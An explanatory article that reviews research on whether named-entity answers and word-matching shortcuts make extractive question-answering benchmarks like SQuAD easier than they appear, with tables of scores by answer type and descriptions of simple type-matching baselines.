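# Answer-type shortcuts in extractive question answering: do named-entity answers make benchmarks easier than they look?

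## Span-based question answering and the answer-type shortcut

Extractive question answering, also known as span-based question answering, is a natural language processing task in which a system answers a question about a passage by selecting a continuous stretch of its text, called a span. Researchers use the task to test reading comprehension, reasoning that a system that can pick out the right words for many kinds of question has probably understood the passage.

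The wording of a question can undermine that reasoning. The answer to a "who" question is usually a person, so if the passage names only one person, a program that recognises names can answer correctly without working out what that person did. Type matching means choosing a span because its type fits the question, regardless of what the passage says about it, and word matching means choosing a span because many of the question's words appear near it. The answer-type shortcut is reliance on type matching, alone or with word matching, instead of the understanding the question was meant to test. If benchmarks, the shared test sets researchers use to compare systems, contain many questions that can be answered with this shortcut, their scores may overstate comprehension. Most of the direct evidence comes from systems built between 2016 and 2023.

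The answer-type shortcut is one example of a wider problem. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines shortcuts as statistical correlations in the data that let a model perform well on a task without acquiring all the intended knowledge.

### The Stanford Question Answering Dataset

Much of the research on the shortcut uses one benchmark, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia. They removed images and tables and kept the 23,215 paragraphs of at least 500 characters. Crowdworkers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest segment that answered each. They produced 107,785 question-answer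 pairs.

To discourage word matching, the instructions told workers to use their own words and encouraged hard questions, and the interface disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph. The instructions had no comparable safeguard against type matching, such as asking workers to prefer questions for which the paragraph held several plausible answers.

SQuAD provides no answer choices, so a system must choose its answer from all the spans in the paragraph. A passage of *n* words contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 spans, or 5,050 for a passage of 100 words. If the question asks for a person, a program can rule out nearly all of them before interpreting the passage. The candidates are the remaining spans, which match the answer type the question asks for.

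Two scores measure success. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of questions for which the system's answer is identical to a reference answer, leaving aside punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (*P*), the share of the system's words that occur in the reference answer, with recall (*R*), the share of the reference answer's words that the system returned:

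F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough". After "the" is dropped, the reference answer has four words and the system's answer has two, both of which are in the reference. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, its F1 is the highest score against any of them. The benchmark's F1 is the average over all questions.

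SQuAD needs several reference answers per question because people mark different spans. For the development and test sets, which were kept back for evaluation, other workers supplied at least two more answers to each question. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one of these answers as a human "prediction" and scored it against the rest, which gave people 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1 on the test set. Most disagreements were over whether to include a few inessential words, as in the monsoon example. Models later outscored people on SQuAD's public leaderboard, but Ho and colleagues call those models "brittle" on altered or unfamiliar test data. EM and F1 only compare strings of words, so a correct name gets a full score regardless of how the system found it.

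### How many answers are named entities

A named entity is a phrase that names a particular person, place, organisation or similar. Rajpurkar and colleagues automatically sorted the answers in SQuAD's development set. They separated out the numerical answers, used a grammatical parser to sort the rest by kind of phrase, and split the proper nouns with a named-entity tagger, a program that finds names in text and labels each with a type.

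| Kind of answer | Example | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Other entity | ABC Sports | 15.3% |
| Person | Thomas Coke | 12.9% |
| Location | Germany | 4.4% |
| Other number | 12 | 10.9% |
| Date | 19 October 1512 | 8.9% |
| Common noun phrase | property damage | 31.8% |
| Verb phrase | returned to Earth | 5.5% |
| Adjective phrase | second-largest | 3.9% |
| Clause | to avoid trivialization | 3.7% |
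| Anything else | quietly | 2.7% |

Persons, locations and other entities make up 32.6% of SQuAD answers, or 52.4% with dates and other numbers. Definitions of "named entity" vary in whether they include dates and numbers, so named entities account for about a third or about half of the answers.

Two of the definitions of a named entity come from consecutive competitions in which research teams built taggers on shared data. Tjong Kim Sang's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task* counts times and quantities as named entities along with persons, organisations and locations, although the competition had no separate labels for them. A year later, the *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* mentions only persons, organisations and locations. OntoNotes, a large collection of hand-labelled text, uses a broader definition. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *OntoNotes Release 5.0* lists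 eleven types of name and seven types of value, among them dates, percentages, sums of money and plain numerals, "annotated in a style similar to names". A tagger trained on OntoNotes will therefore label "12" and "19 October 1512", while one that follows the 2003 definition will label neither.

The choice matters because researchers often use off-the-shelf taggers. In *PAQ*, Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021) generated 65 million question-answer pairs from Wikipedia and used a tagger trained on OntoNotes as one of two ways to find likely answers. They warned that such a tagger can pick out unsuitable phrases and miss answers outside its scheme. Any count of "named-entity questions" made with such a tagger is open to both errors.

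The share of entity answers also varies between benchmarks. HotpotQA's questions are supposed to require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, looked at 100 of its examples and found that 68% of the answers were entities, including 30% that were persons. Dates and numbers bring the total to 85%. An estimate from 100 examples can easily be off by several points, and the categories don't match SQuAD's, but the gap between the two datasets is too wide for these differences to explain. HotpotQA is not necessarily easier to answer by type, because in one of its two test settings the system receives eight extra paragraphs along with the two it needs, and these can add more persons, places and dates to choose from.

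### How a question signals its answer type

Some question words settle the answer type almost by themselves. Abney, Collins and Singhal, in *Answer Extraction*, wrote the connection down as rules for a system that the American telephone company AT&T entered in a 1999 competition:

- "Who" and "whom" ask for a person.
- "Where" asks for a location.
- "When" asks for a date.
- "How many" and "how much" ask for a quantity. The system also kept the noun, so that for "how many lives" it ranked "270 lives" above "200 pumpkins".
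- "How tall", "how wide" and "how far" ask for a measurement of length. "How long" may ask for a length or a duration.
- "What" and "which" take their type from the main noun of the phrase that goes with them.

For this last group, the system looked up the noun in a word list. "What company is the largest Japanese ship builder?" asks for an organisation, and "What is the largest city in Germany?" asks for a location. If no rule applied, the system counted any entity as a match.

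These less direct questions are common. Przybyła (2016), in *Boosting Question Answering by Deep Entity Recognition*, built a question-answering system for Polish with 176 patterns for questions whose form shows the answer type. The patterns covered only 36% of the training questions but were right 95% of the time when they applied. For most questions about entities, the system had to use a noun in the question to identify the type. In "Which Russian submarine sank in 2000 with its whole crew?", for example, "submarine" shows that the answer is a vehicle.

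Often the noun in a question does not call for a name. "What reason did the council give?" asks for an explanation, which could be a clause of any length, so a named-entity tagger cannot pick it out. Other questions have no such noun. Li and Roth, in *Learning Question Classifiers*, point out that "What do bats eat?" might call for a food, a plant or an animal. Of the 500 questions on which they tested their classifier, 123 asked for a definition. Even a "where" question can have an answer that is a location but not a name. One of SQuAD's sample questions asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and the answer is "within a cloud".

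Whether the shortcut works also depends on how finely a system divides answer types. Li and Roth used six broad classes and fifty narrow ones, so that for "What Canadian city has the largest population?" a system would need to consider only cities. Their classifier ranked the correct broad class first for 91.0% of the test questions and the correct narrow class first for 84.2%. If a passage mentions Toronto, Ontario and Canada, the narrow class for cities leaves Toronto as the only candidate. But OntoNotes has a single label for countries, cities and states, so a tagger trained on it offers three candidates, and the shortcut can't determine which is correct.

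### Answer types as good engineering

Question-answering systems of the 1990s and 2000s used answer types openly, because they worked. In 1999, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held the first large-scale test of systems that return answers instead of lists of documents. Martin and Lankester, two of the participants, explained the idea in an abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (1999). A question identifies a subject and constrains the form of the answer, so a system finds text that matches the subject and extracts something of the right type from nearby. They added that the answer would "ideally" also stand in the right relationship to the context, which left the one condition that requires comprehension optional.

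The AT&T system ranked candidates first by whether they matched the expected answer type. Among candidates of the right type, it favored those that appeared most often, counting ten points for each occurrence in a top-ranked passage and one point for each occurrence elsewhere. Abney and colleagues report that the system's first five answers included a correct one for 46% of 198 questions, compared with 38.9% for a version that returned short snippets of text without entity extraction. The gain came from questions about persons, locations, dates and quantities, where the success rate was 60%, compared with 15% on all other questions. They attribute wrong rankings partly to the fact that the system ignored the linguistic context in which names appeared.

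A slide from NIST's *Question Answering Techniques* summarized that year's lessons as a recipe for short answers: classify the question, look for nearby entities of the matching type, and fall back on ordinary text retrieval if that fails. In *Statistical Answer-Type Identification in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Prager, Chu-Carroll and Czuba (2002) wrote that all the top-performing systems by then identified an answer type and used it to find or select answers. The systems then dropped the question word, searched with the remaining words in no particular order, and ranked the candidates of the right type. They used from about 10 to about 100 types, with no clear relation between the number of types and performance.

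A later survey, *Retrieving and Reading* (2021), explains that the practice is appealing because, when the answer is a named entity, comparing the entities in a text with the expected type may easily yield the answer. *LiCQA* (2026) continues the practice with a lightweight system that tags the entities in retrieved documents with OntoNotes labels and keeps only those that fit the question. The filter is loose, and for a question about a location it also keeps organisations.

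Filtering candidate answers by type is sensible engineering. Someone who asks who discovered Pluto wants a name, so it helps to remove the dates and places first. These systems also searched large collections, where a correct answer tends to appear in several documents, so counting how often each candidate appeared was a reasonable substitute for reading. A SQuAD question, however, comes with one paragraph and is meant to test whether the system can read.

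### Type matching on three short passages

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2019) present type matching as a "simple baseline algorithm" that runs a named-entity tagger over the passage and returns whatever span has the right type. In their example, the question is who the prime minister of India is, and the tagger finds Manmohan Singh. They note that the method is limited because the answers to many questions do not belong to a particular entity type.

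An invented example shows what the method does as a passage gets harder. The question is always "Who repaired the harbour clock?" and the correct answer is Ilse Brandt. In the last column, a program breaks ties by word matching, counting how many of the words "repaired", "harbour" and "clock" occur in the same sentence as each candidate.

| Passage | Type matching alone | With word matching |
|---|---|---|
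| A storm stopped the harbour clock in 1911. Ilse Brandt repaired it in the spring. | Ilse Brandt (correct) | Ilse Brandt (correct) |
| A storm stopped the harbour clock in 1911. Tomas Reed, the mayor, raised some money. Ilse Brandt repaired the clock in the spring. | Tomas Reed or Ilse Brandt, with nothing to decide between them | Ilse Brandt, by two words to none (correct) |
| A storm stopped the harbour clock in 1911. Tomas Reed, the mayor, wanted the harbour clock repaired by Easter. Ilse Brandt mended it in a week. | Tomas Reed or Ilse Brandt, with nothing to decide between them | Tomas Reed, by three words to none (wrong) |

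When the passage names only one person, type matching always returns that person. This gives the right answer to the original question, but it would also return Ilse Brandt for "Who stopped the harbour clock?", where the right answer is nobody. When the passage names two people, type matching alone has to guess and is right half the time, but word matching then finds the correct person. In the last passage, the question's words appear closest to the wrong man, so word matching picks him. A human reader has no trouble, because they know that "mended" means "repaired" and that wanting a clock repaired is different from repairing it.

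*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) classifies a test question as solvable by type matching if its answer is a named entity and the passage contains no other entity of the same type. For example, a question whose answer is a person meets this rule only if the passage mentions no other person. This strict rule understates how many questions the shortcut can answer. When a passage contains *k* entities of the right type, a program that picks one at random is still right once in *k* attempts on average, and word matching improves its accuracy further.

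### Three claims about the shortcut

Discussions of the shortcut tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

A table of scores by answer type can show whether questions with named-entity answers score higher, but it can't explain why. A name is short and has clear boundaries, so a system that finds the right place in the passage rarely loses marks for including extra words, as it would with a phrase like "movement of the monsoon trough". Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people also score somewhat higher on names than on longer phrases, so higher scores on names don't by themselves show that a system is skipping the passage.

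*Many questions are solvable by the shortcut.* This claim is about the benchmark, so it can be true before anyone has trained a model. Researchers can test it by counting candidates, as in the rule above, or by measuring how many questions a program can answer using only answer types and nearby words. If the shortcut solves many questions, a correct answer is weak evidence of comprehension. This doesn't show how any particular model reached its answer, because a model that read the passage carefully would also get the easy questions right.

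The claim that models use the shortcut is about their behaviour. Correct answers to easy questions cannot establish it, because reading and type matching lead to the same span. The evidence has to come from cases where they lead to different spans. A model that answers "Tomas Reed" on the last passage shows some sign of relying on the shortcut, but a single error is ambiguous, since the model may simply not know that "mended" means "repaired". An experimenter could remove the sentence about the mayor, leave "mended" in place and see whether the answer changes. Even then, a correct answer could come from either reading or type matching, because only one candidate would be left.

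None of the three guarantees the others. A benchmark might contain many questions that the shortcut can solve, even though a good model answers them by reading the passages. A model might rely heavily on type matching and still do no better on names than on other answers, because each passage mentions a dozen people. Measuring how much the shortcut inflates a score requires knowing how many questions it can solve and how many of those the model would have missed without it. Suppose the shortcut can solve 40 questions in a test of 100, and a model answers 38 of them correctly. The inflation is zero if the model would have answered all 38 by reading, but 13 points if it would have answered only 25.

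## How scores vary with the question word and the kind of answer

Systems have scored higher on names, dates and numbers than on other answers since the first model built for SQuAD. Rajpurkar and colleagues used a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with features such as the words a question shares with each sentence and the grammatical links between them. They reported the model's F1 and human F1 on the development set for each kind of answer.

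| Kind of answer | Model F1 | Human F1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 72.1% | 93.9% | 21.8 |
| Other number | 62.5% | 92.9% | 30.4 |
| Person | 56.2% | 95.4% | 39.2 |
| Location | 55.4% | 94.1% | 38.7 |
| Other entity | 52.2% | 92.6% | 40.4 |
| Common noun phrase | 46.5% | 88.3% | 41.8 |
| Adjective phrase | 37.9% | 86.8% | 48.9 |
| Anything else | 34.8% | 86.1% | 51.3 |
| Clause | 34.3% | 84.5% | 50.2 |
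| Verb phrase | 31.2% | 82.4% | 51.2 |

The model averages 59.0% on names, dates and numbers and 42.4% on everything else, a gap of 16.6 points. People average 93.7% and 87.1%, a gap of 6.6 points. These averages weight each kind of answer by how common it is. If the human gap reflects how much easier it is to agree on where a name or date begins and ends, about 10 points of the model's gap remain unexplained. This estimate is rough because people score near the top of the scale, which limits how large their gap can be.

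Rajpurkar and colleagues write that scores are high on dates and numbers because a passage usually contains few plausible candidates and most of the answers are a single word. They add that names of people, places and other things have more competing candidates but are fairly easy to identify by their parts of speech.

### Six systems on the same questions

Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, looked for features that predict which questions stronger systems get right. They used three neural networks from near the top of the SQuAD leaderboard (BiDAF, ReasoNet and FusionNet), each as a single model and as an ensemble, which combines the answers of several trained models. This gave six answers to each of the 10,570 questions in the development set. They called a question easy if all six answers exactly matched a human answer, and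 hard if none of the six matched even partly. Of the questions, 5,874 (55.57%) were easy and 429 (4.06%) were hard.

They read a sample of questions, mostly hard ones, guessed what made them difficult, and turned each guess into a feature that a program could measure. They then checked whether each feature separated easy questions from the rest across the whole development set. It matters that this check includes questions the system answered correctly, because a property that seems to explain its errors may be just as common among its correct answers.

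They measured each feature by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen easy question above a randomly chosen question from the rest. A feature that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. They accepted a feature if it reached 0.6 or improved a classifier that already used the other features.

Readability measures did poorly on this test. A formula that estimates the US school grade needed to read a text scored only 0.53, and a combination of readability measures scored 0.54. One of the easy questions comes with a dense passage on prime elements in commutative rings, but the passage contains an almost word-for-word copy of the question. Rondeau and Hazen infer that the complexity of the reading does not explain why systems fail. Their inference assumes that complicated passages tend to come with complicated questions. Readability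 formulas measure features such as word and sentence length, so the result is weak evidence about questions that need several steps of reasoning.

Rondeau and Hazen found that named-entity answers predicted easy questions, with an AUC of 0.63. They counted an answer as a named entity if at least one of the human answers overlapped with a phrase their tagger labelled as one.

| Type of answer | Questions | Share of the set | Easy |
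|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 968 | 9.16% | 83.37% |
| Number | 618 | 5.85% | 73.46% |
| Person | 956 | 9.04% | 69.67% |
| Place | 632 | 5.98% | 68.99% |
| Other entity | 606 | 5.73% | 68.27% |
| Organisation | 573 | 5.42% | 63.18% |
| All named entities | 4,353 | 41.18% | 72.11% |
| Not a named entity | 6,217 | 58.82% | 44.44% |

Dates raise the average for entities, but entities have an advantage even without them. About 68% of answers that are persons, places or organisations are easy, 23 percentage points more than for answers that are not entities.

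The table also shows how much the mix of answers affects a benchmark's overall result. Weighting the two groups by their size reproduces the overall share of easy questions, apart from a small discrepancy:

0.4118 × 72.11% + 0.5882 × 44.44% ≈ 56%

If 80% of the answers were entities and nothing else changed, the share would be:

0.80 × 72.11% + 0.20 × 44.44% ≈ 67%

The same six systems would then look considerably better without having improved. In practice, benchmarks also differ in other ways. HotpotQA has far more entity answers than SQuAD, but it is harder. In *Bend but Don't Break?*, Pugaliya, Route and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, Google's pre-trained language model, on both datasets. It reached 81% exact match on SQuAD and 44% on HotpotQA.

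### The strategy behind the easy questions

The share of easy questions falls as the passage contains more entities of the same type as the answer. The number of words from the question that appear within ten words of the answer also predicted easy questions, with an AUC of 0.60, even though Rondeau and Hazen counted only exact matches and ignored plurals and synonyms.

One of their examples shows type matching failing. The question asks when the National Football League will again use Roman numerals for the Super Bowl. The passage says that the league announced a change on June 4, 2014, and the numerals will return for Super Bowl LI. All six systems answered with the date, the only one in the passage. The correct answer is "Super Bowl LI", but people rarely answer a "when" question with the name of an event.

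From these results, Rondeau and Hazen infer that the systems behave as if they followed four steps:

1. Work out from the question which types of answer are acceptable.
2. Find the spans of those types in the passage.
3. Rank them by how many question words are nearby and how close those words are.
4. Return the highest-ranked span.

This is close to the recipe that engineers followed openly in 1999, except that these systems learned it from examples. Rondeau and Hazen doubt that the networks carry out the steps literally, but they write that the strategy would reproduce the observed successes and failures. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because a classifier that combined all their features reached an AUC of 0.71, which means it ranked an easy question below one of the others 29% of the time. They also did not run the strategy as a program to see how many questions it answers.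 Other researchers have tested it more directly, with programs built on answer types and nearby words and with models trained only on entity answers.

Rondeau and Hazen think the strategy works because of how crowdworkers wrote the questions. A worker who has just read a difficult passage and doesn't need any information from it will probably find a sentence that states a fact and rephrase it as a question. They call this priming. Nobody had asked the workers how they chose their questions, so Rondeau and Hazen could not confirm this explanation and relied on their own attempts at writing some. They recommend datasets whose questions do not come from the passage, such as SearchQA, which pairs clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with text from web searches.

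Entity answers are also easier on SearchQA. Pugaliya and colleagues found that an entity answer raised the odds of an exact match for all four systems they tested, often by a factor of two or three. Priming may explain why word matching works so well on SQuAD, but the advantage of entity answers does not seem to depend on priming. However, the search engine used to build SearchQA also chose passages that share words with the question.

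### "When", "who", "where" and "what"

"When" questions most consistently get high scores. The answers to "who", "where" and "what" questions are often names, so we might expect these questions to be easy too. The evidence mostly supports this for "who" and is mixed for "where", while "what" covers too many kinds of question to have a single level of difficulty.

Three early neural systems for SQuAD did best on "when" questions. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016) and *Dynamic Coattention Networks For Question Answering* (2016) also report that "why" questions were difficult, and the first notes that answers to "why" questions can be almost any kind of phrase. *A Fully Attention-Based Information Retriever* (2018) calls question type a strong predictor of performance. It separates "how many", "how much" and "how long" from other "how" questions because their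 answers are more predictable.

Pugaliya and colleagues estimated the effect of question words on SQuAD with a regression that could also account for answer length and the words shared between the question and the answer's sentence. For BERT, the odds of an exact match (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 4.05 times as high for "when" questions, 2.83 times as high for "who" and 2.78 times as high for "how many". If BERT answered 80% of otherwise similar questions correctly, it would answer about 92% of "who" questions correctly.

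The pattern for "when" holds across languages. Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues (2019), in *MLQA*, collected questions on English Wikipedia paragraphs and had professional translators put them into Arabic, German, Hindi, Simplified Chinese, Spanish and Vietnamese. The translators then marked the answers in Wikipedia paragraphs in those languages. A multilingual model called XLM, trained only on the English questions in SQuAD, produced these results:

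| Question or answer | Result relative to the model's average in each language |
|---|---|
| "When" questions | Easier in all seven languages |
| "Who" questions | Easier in every language except Hindi, where scores were quite low |
| "Where" questions | Harder in Spanish, German, Chinese and Hindi, but not in Arabic or Vietnamese |
| Dates and times | Easier in all seven languages |
| Numbers | Relatively easy in most languages |

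In all seven languages, answers that contained a named entity were also easier than those that did not, with the largest difference in German. Because the questions are translations of one another and the paragraphs contain matching sentences, the number of competing places is unlikely to differ enough between languages to explain the variation in "where" questions. How well the model transfers from English probably matters too.

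Models do well on "where" questions in some other datasets. *TWEETQA* (2019), which uses questions about social media posts, reports that three neural systems did best on "who" and "where" questions. In *JaQuAD* (2022), a Japanese dataset, a baseline model did best on dates and times, followed by persons, objects and locations.

"What" is by far the most common question word. *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2021) counts 6,073 "what" questions in SQuAD, compared with 1,377 for "who", 864 for "when" and 508 for "where". Many "what" questions ask for names or dates, and programs still rely on the noun after "what" to tell which kind of answer is needed, as in *Learning how to Forget* (2026).

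Counting only "who" and "where" questions can miss many questions with entity answers. In the French dataset *FQuAD* (d'Hoffschmidt, Belblidia and colleagues, 2020), these make up 21.8% of questions, but persons, locations and other proper nouns make up 42.5% of answers. Even if every "who" and "where" question had a name as its answer, nearly half of the names would have to come from questions with other wording.

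Scores vary widely among "what" and "which" questions, so an average for the two would combine very different results. *SberQuAD* (Efimov, Chertok and colleagues, 2019) analyses a Russian dataset that the bank Sberbank modelled on SQuAD. BERT's F1 was 84.8% overall and 91.0% on questions beginning "in which year". On two Russian phrasings of "what is", it was 77.0% and 58.5%, although the lower figure comes from only about 15 questions.

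### Why entity answers score higher

At least four things could explain the advantage of entity answers: they are short, their boundaries are clear, they have fewer competitors of the same type, and people agree on them more often. These explanations overlap. For instance, a short name usually has clear boundaries, which make people more likely to agree on it.

Answer length alone is a weak explanation for the differences in scores. In *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD*, Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg (2018) found that errors became more common as answers grew to about seven words, then slightly less common. But Efimov and colleagues found the highest F1 for answers of two to four words. F1 gives a system some credit for returning part of a longer answer but none for missing a one-word answer. Pugaliya and colleagues also found an effect of question words in a regression that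 included answer length.

The evidence for boundary errors is better. The four neural systems that Wadhwa and colleagues tested chose a span from the correct sentence for 91% to 94% of questions, but their exact-match scores were 66% to 72%, so most of their mistakes happened inside the right sentence. But in some of these mistakes, the system chose the wrong entity. When a question asked for one luxury division of Toyota, a system returned "Acura, Lexus and Infiniti", although Acura belongs to Honda and Infiniti to Nissan.

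Efimov and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they separately scored answers that are exactly one entity and answers that contain an entity along with other words. If clear boundaries were the main cause, scores should be much higher for the single-entity answers.

| System | F1 on all answers | Answer contains an entity | Answer is exactly an entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.2% | 76.4% | 74.5% |
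| DrQA | 75.0% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| R-Net | 77.8% | 80.3% | 81.6% |
| DocQA | 79.5% | 82.6% | 83.6% |
| BERT | 84.8% | 87.0% | 91.2% |

Only BERT showed a large difference. The other systems did better on answers containing an entity, but a cleaner boundary helped them little, and BiDAF did slightly worse with one.

By the looser rule, 42.7% of SberQuAD answers contain an entity, close to the 41.18% that Rondeau and Hazen found for SQuAD with a similar rule and a different tagger. This casts doubt on Efimov and colleagues' suggestion that systems score lower on SberQuAD than on SQuAD partly because fewer of its answers are entities. They compare 13.8% for SberQuAD with 52.4% for SQuAD, but the 13.8% includes only answers that consist entirely of an entity.

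For a feature that is either present or absent, the AUC depends only on how common it is in the two groups being compared, so one can work backwards from the values Rondeau and Hazen report. About 33% of hard questions have entity answers, compared with 53% of easy questions and about 25% of the questions in between, where the six systems had mixed or partial success. Clear boundaries could explain part of the dip in the middle group, since a system usually gets a name either completely right or completely wrong. But they can't explain all of it, because the middle group also includes many questions that at least one system missed altogether.

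Human agreement accounts for part of the gap between entities and other answers, as the SQuAD scores show, but it cannot explain the differences among entities. People scored slightly lower on dates than on persons, at 93.9% and 95.4%, while the logistic regression scored 16 points higher on dates. The six neural systems also scored higher on dates. Dates are easier for programs in particular, probably because passages contain fewer of them and digits make them easy to recognise.

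The best evidence for the effect of competitors comes from comparing entity answers with one another, which removes most of the differences in length and boundaries. Among questions with entity answers, Rondeau and Hazen found that the number of entities of the same type separated hard questions from the rest with an AUC of 0.62. Whether the answer was an entity at all gave an AUC of only 0.54, about the same as readability gave for easy questions. Competitors thus seem to affect whether systems fail completely, while having an entity answer mostly affects whether they all succeed. Passages with many names may also be harder for people, so later work on candidate counts included a human baseline.

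Results on HotpotQA are consistent with this. Pugaliya and colleagues found no significant effect of the question word there, probably because knowing the type of the answer does little to narrow the choice when a question requires facts from two articles. Names are just as short and clearly bounded in HotpotQA as in SQuAD, so those properties should have helped in both. Another possible reason, though, is that most HotpotQA answers are entities whatever the question word, so "who" and "when" do less to distinguish questions. *QuALITY* (2021), a multiple-choice test on long texts, also reports no difference in difficulty between question types. Multiple-choice options usually all fit the question, so type matching rules out few of them.

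The systems' mistakes confirm that they were sensitive to answer type. *Dynamic Coattention Networks For Question Answering* notes that completely wrong answers tended to be the right type, such as a person for a "who" question. Pugaliya and colleagues sampled 100 completely wrong answers from each of four systems and found that between 24% and 39% named the wrong entity of the right type. Such errors are still ambiguous, because a careful reader who misunderstood one sentence could make them too.

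### Recent models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have broken down the accuracy of large language models by answer type on SQuAD-style questions. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) gives the closest recent breakdown, but for a much smaller model, ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters. On SQuAD passages with added distractors, the model correctly answered 54.0% of "who" questions, 54.3% of "what" questions, 56.6% of "where" questions and 41.5% of "why" and "how" questions. "Who" questions had no lead, as one would expect if their lead depends on having few competing answers. The paper's breakdown by answer type is less reliable, because it implies an overall accuracy of about 41%, whereas the breakdown by question word implies about 54%.

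Large language models also make exact match harder to interpret, because they usually write an answer instead of selecting a span. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models about 4,200 questions from four datasets and used language models to judge the answers. Exact match correlated at only 0.22 with human judgements, compared with 0.85 for the best judge. On Quoref, where most of the sampled answers are names, Llama 3.1 70B scored 61.0% by exact match but 89.7% after a judge reviewed the answers marked wrong. Names evidently lose much of their scoring advantage when a model can surround them with other words.

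The size of this error depends on the type of answer. For every type except dates, the judge accepted more than half of the answers that exact match had marked wrong, with the highest shares for places and occupations. A table of exact-match scores by type would therefore partly measure how models phrase their answers. However, the judge's decisions on occupations correlated only weakly with human judgments (0.35).

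Results from related tasks suggest that dates are easy for language models to copy but not necessarily to work out. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a language model extracting information from ultrasound reports got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but did worse on descriptive text. In *Oolong* (2025), which requires models to combine information spread across a long input, questions about time were the hardest, and questions with dates as answers generally had lower scores. *RECKON* (2025), an evaluation of factual knowledge, found that models did worse on "who" and "where" questions than on others.

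## Simple systems built on answer type and nearby words

One way to test Rondeau and Hazen's four-step strategy is to build a system that can do little except match answer types and nearby words. If it scores well, a high score on the benchmark does not require more than this matching. The shortcut can solve at least as much of the benchmark as this system does, and a better-built version might solve more.

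*A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) tested a simple classifier on an older benchmark. Each question is a line from a news article's bullet-point summary with one name removed, and the system must choose the missing name from the roughly 26 in the article. The classifier compared the names on features such as how often each appears and whether the words beside it match the words beside the gap. It answered 67.9% of the CNN test questions correctly, compared with 63.8% for the best neural network from the benchmark's creators. The benchmark replaces all names with anonymous markers, which hide whether a name belongs to a person or a place. The result therefore shows how well a system can do with nearby words when the choices are already limited to names.

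### The context/type matching heuristic

In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) applied the argument to SQuAD. Research groups were then building increasingly complex neural networks and justifying each part by removing it and measuring how much performance dropped. This procedure can show that a part helps its own network, but it doesn't show that a much simpler network would do worse.

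One SQuAD question is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage mentions building activity in numerous palaces and churches, then lists examples with dates: Krasinski Palace (1677-1683), Wilanow Palace (1677-1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692). A reader needs both parts to know that these are building dates. A program can answer without the first part by using what Weissenborn and colleagues call the context/type matching heuristic, which selects a span that has the expected type and is close to important words from the question. Three date ranges fit "when", and the heuristic picks the third because it directly follows the church's name.

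Counting nearby words would not quite settle this example, because the church's name also comes soon after the Wilanow dates. A system has to learn that dates in brackets usually belong to the name before them.

Their first system is a bag-of-words model, which mostly ignores word order. It represents words by embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. For every span of up to ten words, starting at word *s* and ending at word *e*, it computes a score:

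*g*(*s*, *e*) = *g*_type(*s*, *e*) + *g*_ctxt(*s*, *e*)

The span with the highest score is the answer. The system computes the two parts as follows:

1. It reads the expected type off the question by taking the question word or words, such as "who" or "how many". After "what" or "which", it takes the first noun phrase instead, such as "year" in "what year did".
2. It combines the embeddings of the words in each span with those of the five words on either side. These neighbours can help to identify the type, as "president" does before a person's name.
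3. A small neural network compares the span with the expected type and produces *g*_type. The network learns from SQuAD's training questions which spans suit which types, so the system needs no named-entity tagger.
4. For *g*_ctxt, the system marks the passage words that match words in the question. It averages these marks over the 5, 10 and 20 words to the left and right of the span, and adds up the averages using learned weights.

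The marks in the last step are called word-in-question features, and there are two of them. The first is 1 if the passage word also occurs in the question and 0 if it does not. The second also gives credit for related words and gives more weight to rare ones. It divides one unit of weight for each question word among all the words of the passage, with the largest shares going to the most similar words. If only identical words counted as similar, the weight of a passage word *x* would be:

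*w*(*x*) = (occurrences of *x* in the question) / (occurrences of *x* in the passage)

A word that occurs once in both the question and the passage gets a weight of 1, while a question word that occurs four times in the passage gets 1/4 at each occurrence. A rare name such as "Kazimierz" therefore gets more weight than a word that appears often in the passage.

Like the word-matching program in the harbour clock example, the model has almost no means of working out who did what.

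### How many questions the heuristic answers

The bag-of-words model reached 56.2% F1 and 43.8% exact match on SQuAD's development set, ahead of Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression at 51.0% and 40.0%. On the development set of NewsQA, a benchmark of questions about CNN news stories, it reached 37.6% F1 and 25.8% exact match. Weissenborn and colleagues conclude that a very simple system can at least partly answer more than half of SQuAD's questions and more than a third of NewsQA's. F1 is an average that includes partial credit, however, and not a share of questions. Measured by exact match, the model answered about 44% of SQuAD's questions and 26% of NewsQA's.

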